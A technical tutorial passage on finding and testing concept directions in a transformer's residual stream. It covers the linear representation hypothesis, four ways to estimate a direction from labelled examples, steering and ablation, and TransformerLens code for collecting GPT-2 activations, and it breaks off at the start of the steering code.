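# Learning concept directions in a transformer's residual stream with TransformerLens

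## What a concept direction is, and where a transformer could hold one

A language model turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers that change from layer to layer. A concept direction is a vector in the same space that tracks one human-readable property of the text, such as whether a review is favourable, whether a statement is true, or whether a noun refers to a woman or a man. To measure the property in new text, one calculates how far the model's internal vector at some layer points along the direction. Researchers use concept directions to monitor what a model has computed about its input, and some add them to the model's internal vectors as it runs to change its output. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library, gives access to the vectors needed for both uses.

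Each concept direction is defined at a particular place in the model, and the choice of place matters. The earliest place is the token embedding, the fixed vector the model looks up for a word before any layer runs. The latest is the vector from which the model predicts the next word.

### One sentence through the model

GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict text from left to right. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation as a series of additions.

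First, a tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an ID number. The embedding matrix has one row per token in the vocabulary, and the model uses each ID to look up that token's row, called the token embedding. The embedding for "bad" is the same in every sentence. Some models, including GPT-2, also add a vector that marks the token's position.

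The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds to it twice. If r is the vector at one position, then

r′ = r + attention(r at this position and all earlier ones)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

and r″ goes on to the next layer.

Only attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads. A head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, applies a learned matrix to the vectors there, and adds the weighted sum to the current position. At "bad", a head can therefore add information from "not". The vector at "not" never receives anything from "bad", so the sentiment of the whole phrase is available only at "bad" or a later token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then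 works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size.

Attention and the MLP both receive a normalised copy of the vector. LayerNorm, the usual form, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses a simpler version that only divides by the root mean square. Either way, the normalised copy depends on the direction of the residual stream vector and hardly at all on its length.

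After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each possible next token. Each token's score is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's column, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have written. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that information persists unless a later layer writes its negative, and they report hints that some components do this. They also consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so the unembedding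 is not the inverse of the embedding. In the models they examined, token embeddings and unembeddings shared some dimensions but not others, so a direction from one end of the residual stream may not work at the other.

### Direction, projection and cosine similarity

We have no particular reason to expect a concept to occupy a single coordinate of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A concept that lay on the 17th coordinate before the rotation would lie across many coordinates afterwards. This is why researchers look for directions, which can point anywhere in the space.

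If the residual stream had only two dimensions, the direction for positive sentiment might be (3, 4). This vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing it by 5 gives the unit-length direction u = (0.6, 0.8). An activation is the value of the residual stream on a given input, at a given layer and position. Its projection onto u is their dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the activation (2, 1), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Dividing the projection by the activation's length gives the cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

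| Activation | Projection onto u | Cosine similarity with u |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| (20, 10) | 20.0 | 0.89 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | −2.2 | −0.98 |

The second activation is ten times the first, so its projection is ten times as large and its cosine similarity is the same. The projection also splits an activation into a multiple of u and a remainder at right angles to u. For (2, 1), these are 2.0 × u and (0.8, −0.6). Steering a model means adding a multiple of u to the activation while the model runs. Ablation means subtracting the multiple of u already in the activation, here 2.0 × u, and keeping the remainder.

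Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value near zero between two concept directions is weak evidence that the model treats the concepts as unrelated. However, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that activations are spread unevenly across directions in every layer of three early models, so two activations with nothing obvious in common can have a high cosine similarity.

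### From word arithmetic to the linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meaning lies in directions became popular before transformers existed. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a recurrent network to predict words and examined its input lookup table, the counterpart of a transformer's token embeddings. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars". Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". They then wrote 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", computed saw − see + return, and took the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result. Their largest vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while random guessing would be right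 far less than 1% of the time.

The result is real but weaker than its popular version suggests. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, repeated the arithmetic on vectors from word2vec, a later method, without the usual rule that excludes the three words in the question as answers. The nearest word was then the starting word (here, "king") in 93% of cases. With the rule in place, accuracy in one set of vectors was 60%, but picking the nearest neighbour of the starting word scored about 24% without any arithmetic. On plurals that shortcut reached 70%, because a plural usually lies close to its singular whether or not a consistent plural direction exists. Accuracy also depends heavily on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reached 75% on one collection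 of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one.

The linear representation hypothesis applies the same idea to the internal vectors of neural networks in general. In its strong version, all the features a network uses correspond to directions. Counterexamples include circular arrangements for days of the week. The weak version is that some features correspond to directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute this version, since a defender can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". They propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature and test data for each claim, and state whether they are claiming that a linear readout can recover the feature or that the model uses it in producing its output.

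*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the best-known formal version of this hypothesis and separates three meanings of "linear". The first is that differences between paired words, such as queen − king and woman − man, point the same way. The second, the measurement sense, is that a linear classifier can read the concept off the model's internal vector. The third, the intervention sense, is that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

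Their link between word pairs and measurement takes one line of algebra. Write λ for the model's final vector and γ(y) for the unembedding of the word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

If all the female-minus-male differences are positive multiples of one direction g, the right-hand side is a positive number times λ·g, so the same g measures gender for every such pair. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they found directions of this kind for gender, English versus French, and several grammatical contrasts, but not for the part-whole relation.

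The derivation works because the model computes the probabilities from λ with only a dot product and a softmax. A middle-layer vector must also pass through the remaining attention and MLP layers, so the algebra no longer applies. Park and colleagues call λ an "embedding", but it is the vector at the end of the residual stream. Their theorems don't cover token embeddings or any layer before the last.

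Park and colleagues also warn about cosine similarity. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix, and every final vector by the inverse transpose of that matrix, leaves the model's predictions exactly the same but can change the angles between concept directions. For example, a matrix that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the cosine similarity of those two directions from 0 to 0.71. They instead use an inner product computed from the covariance of the unembedding vectors, under which concepts that can vary independently should lie at right angles. Most practical work still uses the ordinary dot product, which often works well enough, though this has to be tested in each case. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point by treating the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count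 as the same, so two studies can be compared only once each has specified this.

### Why the token embedding is not enough

A model looks up a token's embedding from the token alone, so the embedding's projection onto any direction is the same wherever the token occurs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists examples where this is misleading. "Bad" has the same embedding in "Not too bad actually" as in "a bad film", and "bank" has one embedding for both the riverbank and the lender. "The world is flat" is false as a sentence, although no single word in it is false.

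If a sentence is represented by the average of its word embeddings, its score along a direction is the average of its word scores, and for some concepts no direction can make that work. "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, while "Paris is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in France" are false. The two true sentences together contain the same words as the two false ones, so the two pairs have the same total score along any direction, and no direction can place both true sentences above both false ones. Negation causes similar trouble because a fixed score for "not" would have to be positive to make "not bad" positive and negative to make "not good" negative. Something has to combine the words first, and in a transformer the layers do this.

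Token embeddings can still be useful. "Queen" is female in nearly every context and "excellent" is usually praise, so a direction in the embeddings may work quite well for concepts that single words express, though how well has to be measured.

There is evidence that the layers change a word's vector a great deal. Ethayarajh measured how much of the variation in a word's vectors across different contexts a single static vector could explain. In GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, it was under 5% on average in every layer, and the vectors for one word in different contexts were less alike in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This shows that a word's vector depends on its context, but not whether that context is represented along a usable direction for sentiment or truth.

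### Why later layers should help, and why the last may not

Because later layers have combined the words, they should hold context-dependent concepts better than token embeddings do. The following experiments test this claim. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) gives a common summary of earlier work that is consistent with it: lower layers hold surface and lexical features, middle layers hold syntax, and upper layers hold more abstract meaning. The same passage cites Skean and colleagues (2025), who found that vectors from intermediate layers consistently beat those from the final layer on practical tasks.

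A plausible reason is that the last layers also have to prepare the prediction of the next token. At the word "bad" in the example sentence, the final vector has to give high scores to a full stop, a comma and perhaps "at" (as in "at all"). The reviewer's rather liking the film matters at that point only as far as it affects the next token. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes two competing pressures, first to build up a full representation of the input and then to resolve it into a prediction. Its evidence comes from brain recordings, which intermediate layers predict best. As models improve at prediction, their most predictive and most descriptive layers also move further apart. A match with brain activity is only indirect evidence about concept directions, but the proposed mechanism would apply to them as well.

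The change seems to be more abrupt in some models than in others. In one analysis, *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applies the output step to earlier layers to measure how strongly each already predicts the known next word. The strength of this prediction changes sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but builds up gradually in Pythia. A direction from GPT-2's final layer may therefore lie in a rather different space from one computed a layer earlier.

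The formal results concern the final layer, but Lee and colleagues find that the clearest linear structure in experiments repeatedly appears in intermediate layers, and they list the reason as an open problem. What a layer writes stays in the residual stream until something cancels it, so performance need not decline towards the end. If only gathering context mattered, a direction should separate examples better with every layer up to the last, but if preparing the next token crowds the concept out, performance should peak earlier and then fall. Either way, the token embedding should do worst for a concept like truth, because no single word determines whether a statement is true.

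## Four ways to compute a direction from labelled examples

Computing a direction at any layer starts with a set of positive texts, which show the concept, and a set of negative texts, which don't. The researcher runs the model on every text and saves one activation from each, often the residual stream vector at the last token. The task is then to find a single direction that captures the difference between the positive and negative activations.

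Defining a concept's direction through examples comes from research on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of a concept such as stripes, added a set of random pictures, and trained a linear classifier on one layer's activations to distinguish the two sets. A linear classifier divides the activation space with a flat boundary, and they called the vector perpendicular to that boundary a concept activation vector. To estimate how much stripes matter for recognizing zebras, they calculated whether moving the activation slightly along the vector would raise the network's "zebra" score. The network didn't need a separate category for stripes, and in some experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

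Researchers who study language models have kept this idea but use several formulas for the vector.

### The formulas

Let μ₊ be the average of the positive activations and μ₋ the average of the negative ones. The mean-difference direction is

d = μ₊ − μ₋

This method needs no optimisation and has no settings to choose. Adding d to every negative activation moves their average exactly onto the positive average. The method assumes that the two sets differ on average only in the concept, so both should have the same mix of topics, lengths and wordings. It assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions.

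The expected squared error of d is the total variance within a class multiplied by (1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of examples in the two classes, so doubling the data halves the error. Braun measured how quickly the direction stabilises as examples are added, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. For most sets, the direction from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, so directions from two independent samples would be somewhat less similar.

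A second formula corrects the mean difference for noise that the dimensions share:

d = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

C is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how the dimensions vary together around each class's average. This method, linear discriminant analysis, finds the direction along which the distance between the class averages is largest relative to the spread within each class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no classifier can do better.

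The correction needs much more data because C has about 8.4 million distinct entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant k to its diagonal, which gives (C + kI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix. As k grows, the direction of the result approaches that of the plain mean difference.

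Logistic regression, the most common linear probe, fits a classifier directly. It models the probability that an activation x is positive as

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

and adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average of −log P(correct label) + k|w|²

In logistic regression, the direction is the weight vector w. The method assumes that the log-odds of the positive class are a linear function of the activation, but it doesn't require each class's activations to be Gaussian. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that if they are Gaussian with equal covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis.

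The regularisation term k|w|² penalises large weights, and it affects the direction of w as well as its length. A flat boundary can separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling, as long as the points are affinely independent. Without a penalty, the weights then grow without limit and w turns towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. With a very strong penalty, w shrinks towards zero and the model gives every example nearly the same probability. The gradient of the data loss with respect to w is then proportional to μ₊ − μ₋, so logistic regression also returns the mean-difference direction. Researchers normally choose k by testing several values on held-out examples.

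The last formula starts from contrastive pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in the concept. Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for the difference between the two activations in each pair. The first principal component is the unit-length vector v that maximises

(v·Δ₁)² + (v·Δ₂)² + … + (v·Δₙ)²

This variant became popular through representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed in *Representation Engineering* (2023) as a way to read and control high-level concepts in language models. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the method as applying principal component analysis to the differences between last-token activations, with a supervised linear probe as an alternative.

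The method assumes that the concept is the largest consistent source of variation among the differences. It works without labels for which member of a pair is positive, because Δ and −Δ have the same squared projection. For the same reason, the sign of v is arbitrary, and the researcher needs a few labelled examples to set it. Standard software subtracts the average of its inputs before finding components. If every Δ is positive minus negative, that average is the mean difference, and subtracting it removes what the researcher wanted to find. Skipping the subtraction, or reversing a random half of the pairs, avoids this.

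Fitting any of the four directions takes little compute compared with running the model to collect activations. Inverting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes roughly as much arithmetic as running a 7-billion-parameter model on ten tokens. Logistic regression is iterative and needs a search over k, but this usually takes seconds or minutes per layer. Compute becomes a serious concern with methods such as RLACE, which trains a direction and a classifier against each other, or methods that run the model repeatedly to find the direction that most affects its output.

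### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with the positive class centred on (1, 0) and the negative class on (−1, 0), so the class means differ by (2, 0). Both classes have Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between the coordinates. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it can't separate them on its own.

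Projecting onto the mean difference keeps only the first coordinate. Its average is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the dividing line is at zero, each average is one standard deviation from it, so about 84% of activations fall on the correct side.

For the corrected direction, the covariance matrix C has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its inverse is 1/0.19 times the matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), so C⁻¹(2, 0) is proportional to (1, −0.9). The score is now the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second. The class averages are still 1 and −1, but the variance falls to

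1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The standard deviation is therefore 0.44, which puts each average 2.3 standard deviations from the dividing line. About 99% of activations fall on the correct side.

The correction helps, for example, with the activation (0.5, 1.4), which belongs to the negative class. The mean difference misclassifies it because its first coordinate is above zero. But its second coordinate is far above the average of 0, which suggests that noise has pushed up both coordinates. The corrected score is 0.5 − 0.9 × 1.4 = −0.76, which is negative and so gives the correct class.

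The principal component depends on how well the pairs match. If the two members of each pair have identical noise, it cancels, every difference is (2, 0), and the component is the mean difference. If their noise is independent, the component tilts towards (1, 1), the direction in which the noise varies most, and accuracy falls to 77%.

| Method | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Correctly sorted |
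|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| Inverse-covariance correction | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 99% |
| Correction with k = 1 on the diagonal | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 94% |
| Logistic regression, ample data, no penalty | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 99% |
| First principal component, independent noise | (1, 0.38) | 21°, on the other side | 77% |

### Why the best classifier may be the wrong direction

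The corrected direction is the best classifier in this example, but the classes differ only in the first coordinate. The −0.9 cancels noise. Marks and Tegmark describe the same problem for truth. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. If the unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements, it drops out of the mean difference. Logistic regression, however, tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature to reduce interference. The resulting vector separates true statements from false ones well, but it no longer points along the truth direction.

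The tilt helps when classifying new text of the same kind, but it can do harm when steering. In the example, adding (2, 0) to the average negative activation gives the average positive one. Raising the corrected score by the same amount along (1, −0.9) means adding about (1.1, −1.0). This moves the first coordinate only 55% of the way to the positive average and lowers the second, which had nothing to do with the concept.

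Ablation gives an even clearer result. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, from which no linear classifier can recover the class. After removing the component along (1, −0.9) instead, a classifier can still classify 69% of the activations correctly. Marks and Tegmark cite a general theorem by Belrose and colleagues that explains this. When the class means are equal, the best linear predictor gives the same answer for every activation. Removing a single direction makes the means equal only if that direction is the mean difference.

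Marks and Tegmark also tested the distinction in Llama 2. They computed directions from statements about which country a city is in, then added or subtracted them while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference direction scored 0.77, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. The scores were 0.19 and 0.90 for making true statements look false.

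This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine which direction to use for steering, but the size of the gap varies. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions scored 0.55 and 0.58 for turning false into true, and logistic regression did better at turning true into false, at 0.99 against 0.89. The scaling may also explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark chose the length of each shift so that the probe would give the shifted average false statement the same score as the average true one. As in the two-dimensional example, such a shift along a tilted direction can cover much less of the distance between the averages.

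Braun found real cases like the example. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the two classes overlapped along the mean difference but separated completely under linear discriminant analysis. However, he fitted the classifier to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and then plotted the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a classifier could completely separate even randomly labelled classes, so new examples would be needed to tell how much of the separation was real.

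When the classes are far apart, the choice of formula hardly affects accuracy. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 reasoning problems with 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 dimensions. The mean difference classified 99.75% of held-out examples correctly at its best layer, and a logistic regression probe matched that at its own best layer. The task was easy, though, since a classifier using only word frequencies reached 96%.

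### Choosing the examples

The formulas can only find a difference that the examples contain. Contrastive pairs are the most controlled kind of data. In Braun's experiments, both members of a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The mean of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two class means, so matching the examples differently would not change the mean-difference direction. Pairing still helps because it gives both classes the same questions, which cancels much of the noise they share.

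Pairs also let you check whether a single direction describes a behaviour well. If the individual differences point in many directions, they partly cancel when averaged, so the average vector is shorter than a typical difference. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest, which suggests that no single direction describes the hardest behaviours well.

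Many concepts, such as fantasy stories, have no clear opposite from which to build pairs. A researcher can instead compare the target texts with a broad sample of other text, much as Kim and colleagues compared pictures of stripes with random pictures. The resulting vector also captures whatever else the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties that CEOs wear. The comparison set helps to define the concept. Kim and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, which gives a vector for what is specific to stripes.

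Any two sets of examples will produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures each time, and kept only concepts whose effect on the network's output was consistent.

Using the average of the target activations on its own, with nothing subtracted, works poorly. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why by splitting each activation into three parts:

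x = αf + b + noise

Here f is the direction for the behaviour, α is its strength, and b is a large offset that nearly all the model's activations share. Averaging activations over many target texts removes most of the noise but leaves αf + b. Averaging activations over general text gives roughly b, so subtracting this second average leaves roughly αf. This subtraction is called mean-centring. A mean difference between two classes doesn't need this extra step, because both averages contain b and it cancels.

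The offset can hide the concept almost entirely. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and found the tokens that each average most resembled. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". They also steered GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to perform six simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%, although it did not help at every layer.

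Not subtracting an overall mean may also explain an apparent exception to Marks and Tegmark's result. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to change facts in Llama 2, such as making it place Paris in Germany. Directions from a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between classes, succeeded 69% of the time, against 55% for averaged activations. Chanin et al. averaged the activations for each country without subtracting an overall mean, scaled every average to the same length, and added the difference between the new country's vector and the old one's. If both vectors consist mainly of the shared offset, they are nearly parallel, so their difference is short and the edit is weak.

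Centring also matters when a researcher scores new text with a finished direction. Nabi first subtracts the average training activation, so the score is (x − μ)·d/|d|. When the classes are the same size, this puts zero halfway between their averages. Subtracting the average shifts every text's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But it can change cosine similarities a lot, because they depend on the origin.

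### Choosing the token and the prompt

The researcher also has to decide which token's activation to use. The last token is a common choice because only its activation can depend on the whole text. Jorgensen and colleagues instead average the activations over all tokens. Averaging suits a property such as genre, which runs through a whole story, but it also includes early tokens that come before anything relevant in the text.

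To find the right position, Marks and Tegmark ran Llama 2 on a false statement, replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a true version, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" to "true". The effect was strong at the word they had changed, the statement's last word, the punctuation after it, and the very end of the prompt. They used the activation at the punctuation mark. At the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements that ended in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. In the largest model, the punctuation mark had a strong effect for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words, so the best position can depend on the text as well as the model.

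For concepts that concern one word or name, a natural choice is to take the activation at the last token of that word or name. Chanin and colleagues took the activation for "Berlin" at "lin", the second of its two tokens.

Small changes in token position can have large effects on steering. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested four tokens that end every chat prompt in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These tokens are the same in every prompt and only mark the start of the assistant's reply. Directions from one of them steered the model successfully towards 74.5% of about 100 fears, while directions from the next token succeeded for only 9.3%. For moods, the token that worked best for fears had a success rate of 72.5%, while another reached 99%. These figures come from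 a more complex estimator, but the pattern was similar with mean differences, principal components and logistic regression. The researchers also chose a token separately at each layer, taking the one with the most attention to the words that introduced the concept. This method steered the model successfully towards 78.2% of 512 concepts, compared with 61.3% for the best fixed token.

The text around an example also matters, because a model predicting the next word may not represent the concept at the chosen position. Zou and colleagues therefore place each example in a template that asks about the concept. For happiness, the prompt begins "Consider the amount of happiness in the following", gives the text, and ends just where the model would state the amount. They report that even striking examples did not guarantee a clear response on their own, but that unlabelled texts could work with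 the template. For behaviours such as honesty, they compare prompts that require the behaviour with prompts that don't. Davarmanesh and colleagues put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before only half of their prompts.

With such prompts, the direction may partly represent the instruction rather than the concept. Braun compared seven prompt designs, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, five worked examples or a ready-made answer. With an instruction and no ready-made answer, ten pairs were enough for the direction to stabilise for most behaviours. This is expected because the same instruction adds much the same difference to every pair, and it doesn't show that the direction is more accurate. The directions from all seven designs steered about equally well on average when he tested them on plain prompts without instructions. Yet directions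 for the same behaviour, at the same layer of the same model, had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Braun attributes part of this to token position. At the end of a question the model is computing which answer to give, whereas after a ready-made answer it is computing what comes next.

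## Collecting activations and testing a direction in TransformerLens

Going from labelled texts to a steered model takes about 60 lines of Python with TransformerLens. Neel Nanda created the library for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithms a trained network has learned. According to its README, TransformerLens can load more than 9,000 models. GPT-2 small is convenient to start with because it has only 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and it runs on a laptop.

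TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes the hook points through which the library gives access to a model. A hook point is a named place in the model that normally passes its input on unchanged. You can attach a function there that saves the vector or returns a different one for the rest of the model to use. The method `run_with_cache` saves the vectors, and `run_with_hooks` runs functions you write yourself.

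### The model and the examples

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")

nouns = ["film", "meal", "hotel", "song", "book", "lecture"]

def sentences(adjectives):
    return [f"The {n} was {a}." for n in nouns for a in adjectives]

train_pos = sentences(["wonderful", "excellent", "superb", "delightful"])
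train_neg = sentences(["terrible", "awful", "dreadful", "horrible"])
test_pos = sentences(["brilliant", "charming"])
test_neg = sentences(["dull", "disappointing"])
```

`set_grad_enabled` turns off the bookkeeping that PyTorch needs only for training. The rest of the block makes 24 training sentences and 12 test sentences for each class. Both classes contain the same nouns equally often, so the nouns cancel in the mean difference. The test adjectives don't occur in the training sentences, so a direction that only picks out the training adjectives can't separate the test classes. A real experiment would need more sentences and more varied ones.

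### Caching every layer

The residual stream has a hook point at the start and end of every layer. TransformerLens numbers layers from 0, so `blocks.0.hook_out` is the stream after the first layer and, in GPT-2 small, `blocks.11.hook_out` is the stream after the last. Most published code uses older names. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both the old and new names.

| Vector | Current name | Older name |
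|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `embed.hook_out` | `hook_embed` |
| Position vector | `pos_embed.hook_out` | `hook_pos_embed` |
| Residual stream entering layer i | `blocks.i.hook_in` | `blocks.i.hook_resid_pre` |
| Residual stream leaving layer i | `blocks.i.hook_out` | `blocks.i.hook_resid_post` |

In GPT-2, `blocks.0.hook_in` is the sum of the token embedding and the position vector, so it changes when a word moves to another place in the sentence. The token embedding alone, which is the same at every position, is at `embed.hook_out`.

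The function below saves 13 vectors for each text, one for the embedding and one for each layer.

```python
layers = [f"blocks.{i}.hook_out" for i in range(bridge.cfg.n_layers)]
names = ["embed.hook_out"] + layers

def collect(texts, batch_size=32):
    rows = []
    for start in range(0, len(texts), batch_size):
        batch = texts[start:start + batch_size]
        _, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(batch, names_filter=names)
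        lengths = [len(bridge.to_str_tokens(t, prepend_bos=False))
                   for t in batch]
        embedded = cache["embed.hook_out"]
        first = torch.stack([embedded[j, -n:].mean(0)
                             for j, n in enumerate(lengths)])
        rest = [cache[name][:, -1] for name in layers]
        rows.append(torch.stack([first, *rest], dim=1))
    return torch.cat(rows)      # texts × 13 × 768
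```

Without `names_filter`, `run_with_cache` would also save every attention pattern and MLP activation, which takes far more memory.

For the 12 layers, the function keeps only the activation at the last token, which here is always the full stop. For the embedding, it averages over all the tokens in the sentence, because every full stop has the same embedding and using the last token would make the difference between the class averages zero. Since only the adjectives differ between the classes, this tests whether the embeddings of new adjectives fall on the correct side of a direction computed from the training adjectives. An adjective that splits into two tokens reduces the share of the other words in the average, so both classes should have similar token counts.

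Whether `[:, -1]` selects the last token of each text depends on how the library pads the batch. All the texts in a batch must have the same number of tokens, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding goes on the right, the last position of a short text holds padding instead of its final token. As of June 2026, the TransformerLens source code pads a list of strings on the left, so every text ends at the last position. It also passes the model an attention mask, which stops the real tokens from attending to the padding, and it corrects the position numbers.

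None of this happens automatically if you call `to_tokens` yourself and pass the resulting tensor of token IDs to the model. Right padding would leave the activations of the real tokens intact, because tokens don't attend to later positions, but you would have to find each text's last token yourself. Left padding would be worse because the real tokens would attend to the padding and receive the wrong position vectors. In the June code, `to_tokens` accepts a `padding_side` argument but never passes it to the tokenizer, so you have to set `bridge.tokenizer.padding_side` to change the side. You can check for padding errors by running a short text alone and then in a batch with longer ones. Its activations should agree up to rounding.

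The library also adds a special token at the start of each text by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a default target. The function leaves this token out of the embedding average. Setting `prepend_bos=False` stops the library from adding the token, but in the June code the setting has no effect when the input to `run_with_cache` is a single string.

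"hello", " hello" and "Hello" are three different tokens. If a concept depends on one word, `to_str_tokens` shows where that word begins and ends, and `get_token_position` finds the index of a given token. If the index is off by one, the cause is usually a missing space or an unexpected start token.

### Computing and scoring the direction

```python
P, N = collect(train_pos), collect(train_neg)
d = P.mean(0) - N.mean(0)                   # 13 × 768
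u = d / d.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
mid = (P.mean(0) + N.mean(0)) / 2

def score(texts):
    return ((collect(texts) - mid) * u).sum(-1)   # texts × 13

hit_pos = (score(test_pos) > 0).float().mean(0)
hit_neg = (score(test_neg) < 0).float().mean(0)
accuracy = (hit_pos + hit_neg) / 2
```

Each row of `d` is the mean-difference direction at one depth, and the corresponding row of `u` is that direction scaled to length 1. The score is the projection after subtracting the midpoint between the class averages, so a positive score means favourable. The last line gives 13 accuracies, starting with the embedding.

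Reporting only the best of the 13 accuracies overstates how well the method works. If no layer contained usable information, each accuracy on 24 independent test sentences would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and the highest of 13 independent accuracies would average about 67%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces this effect, but the 24 sentences contain only four new adjectives, which makes each result noisier. It is safer to choose the layer on one held-out set and report its accuracy on another.

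To use a different estimator, such as logistic regression, you only need to replace the line that computes `d`. The model doesn't have to run on the training texts again.

### Steering and ablation

Next, we test whether the direction affects the model's output. Each prompt below describes a show as brilliant or dull, then ends with an unfinished sentence about the whole evening for the model to continue.

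```python
layer = 6
row = layer + 1                  # row 0 is the embedding
name = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_out"
assert name in bridge.hook_dict

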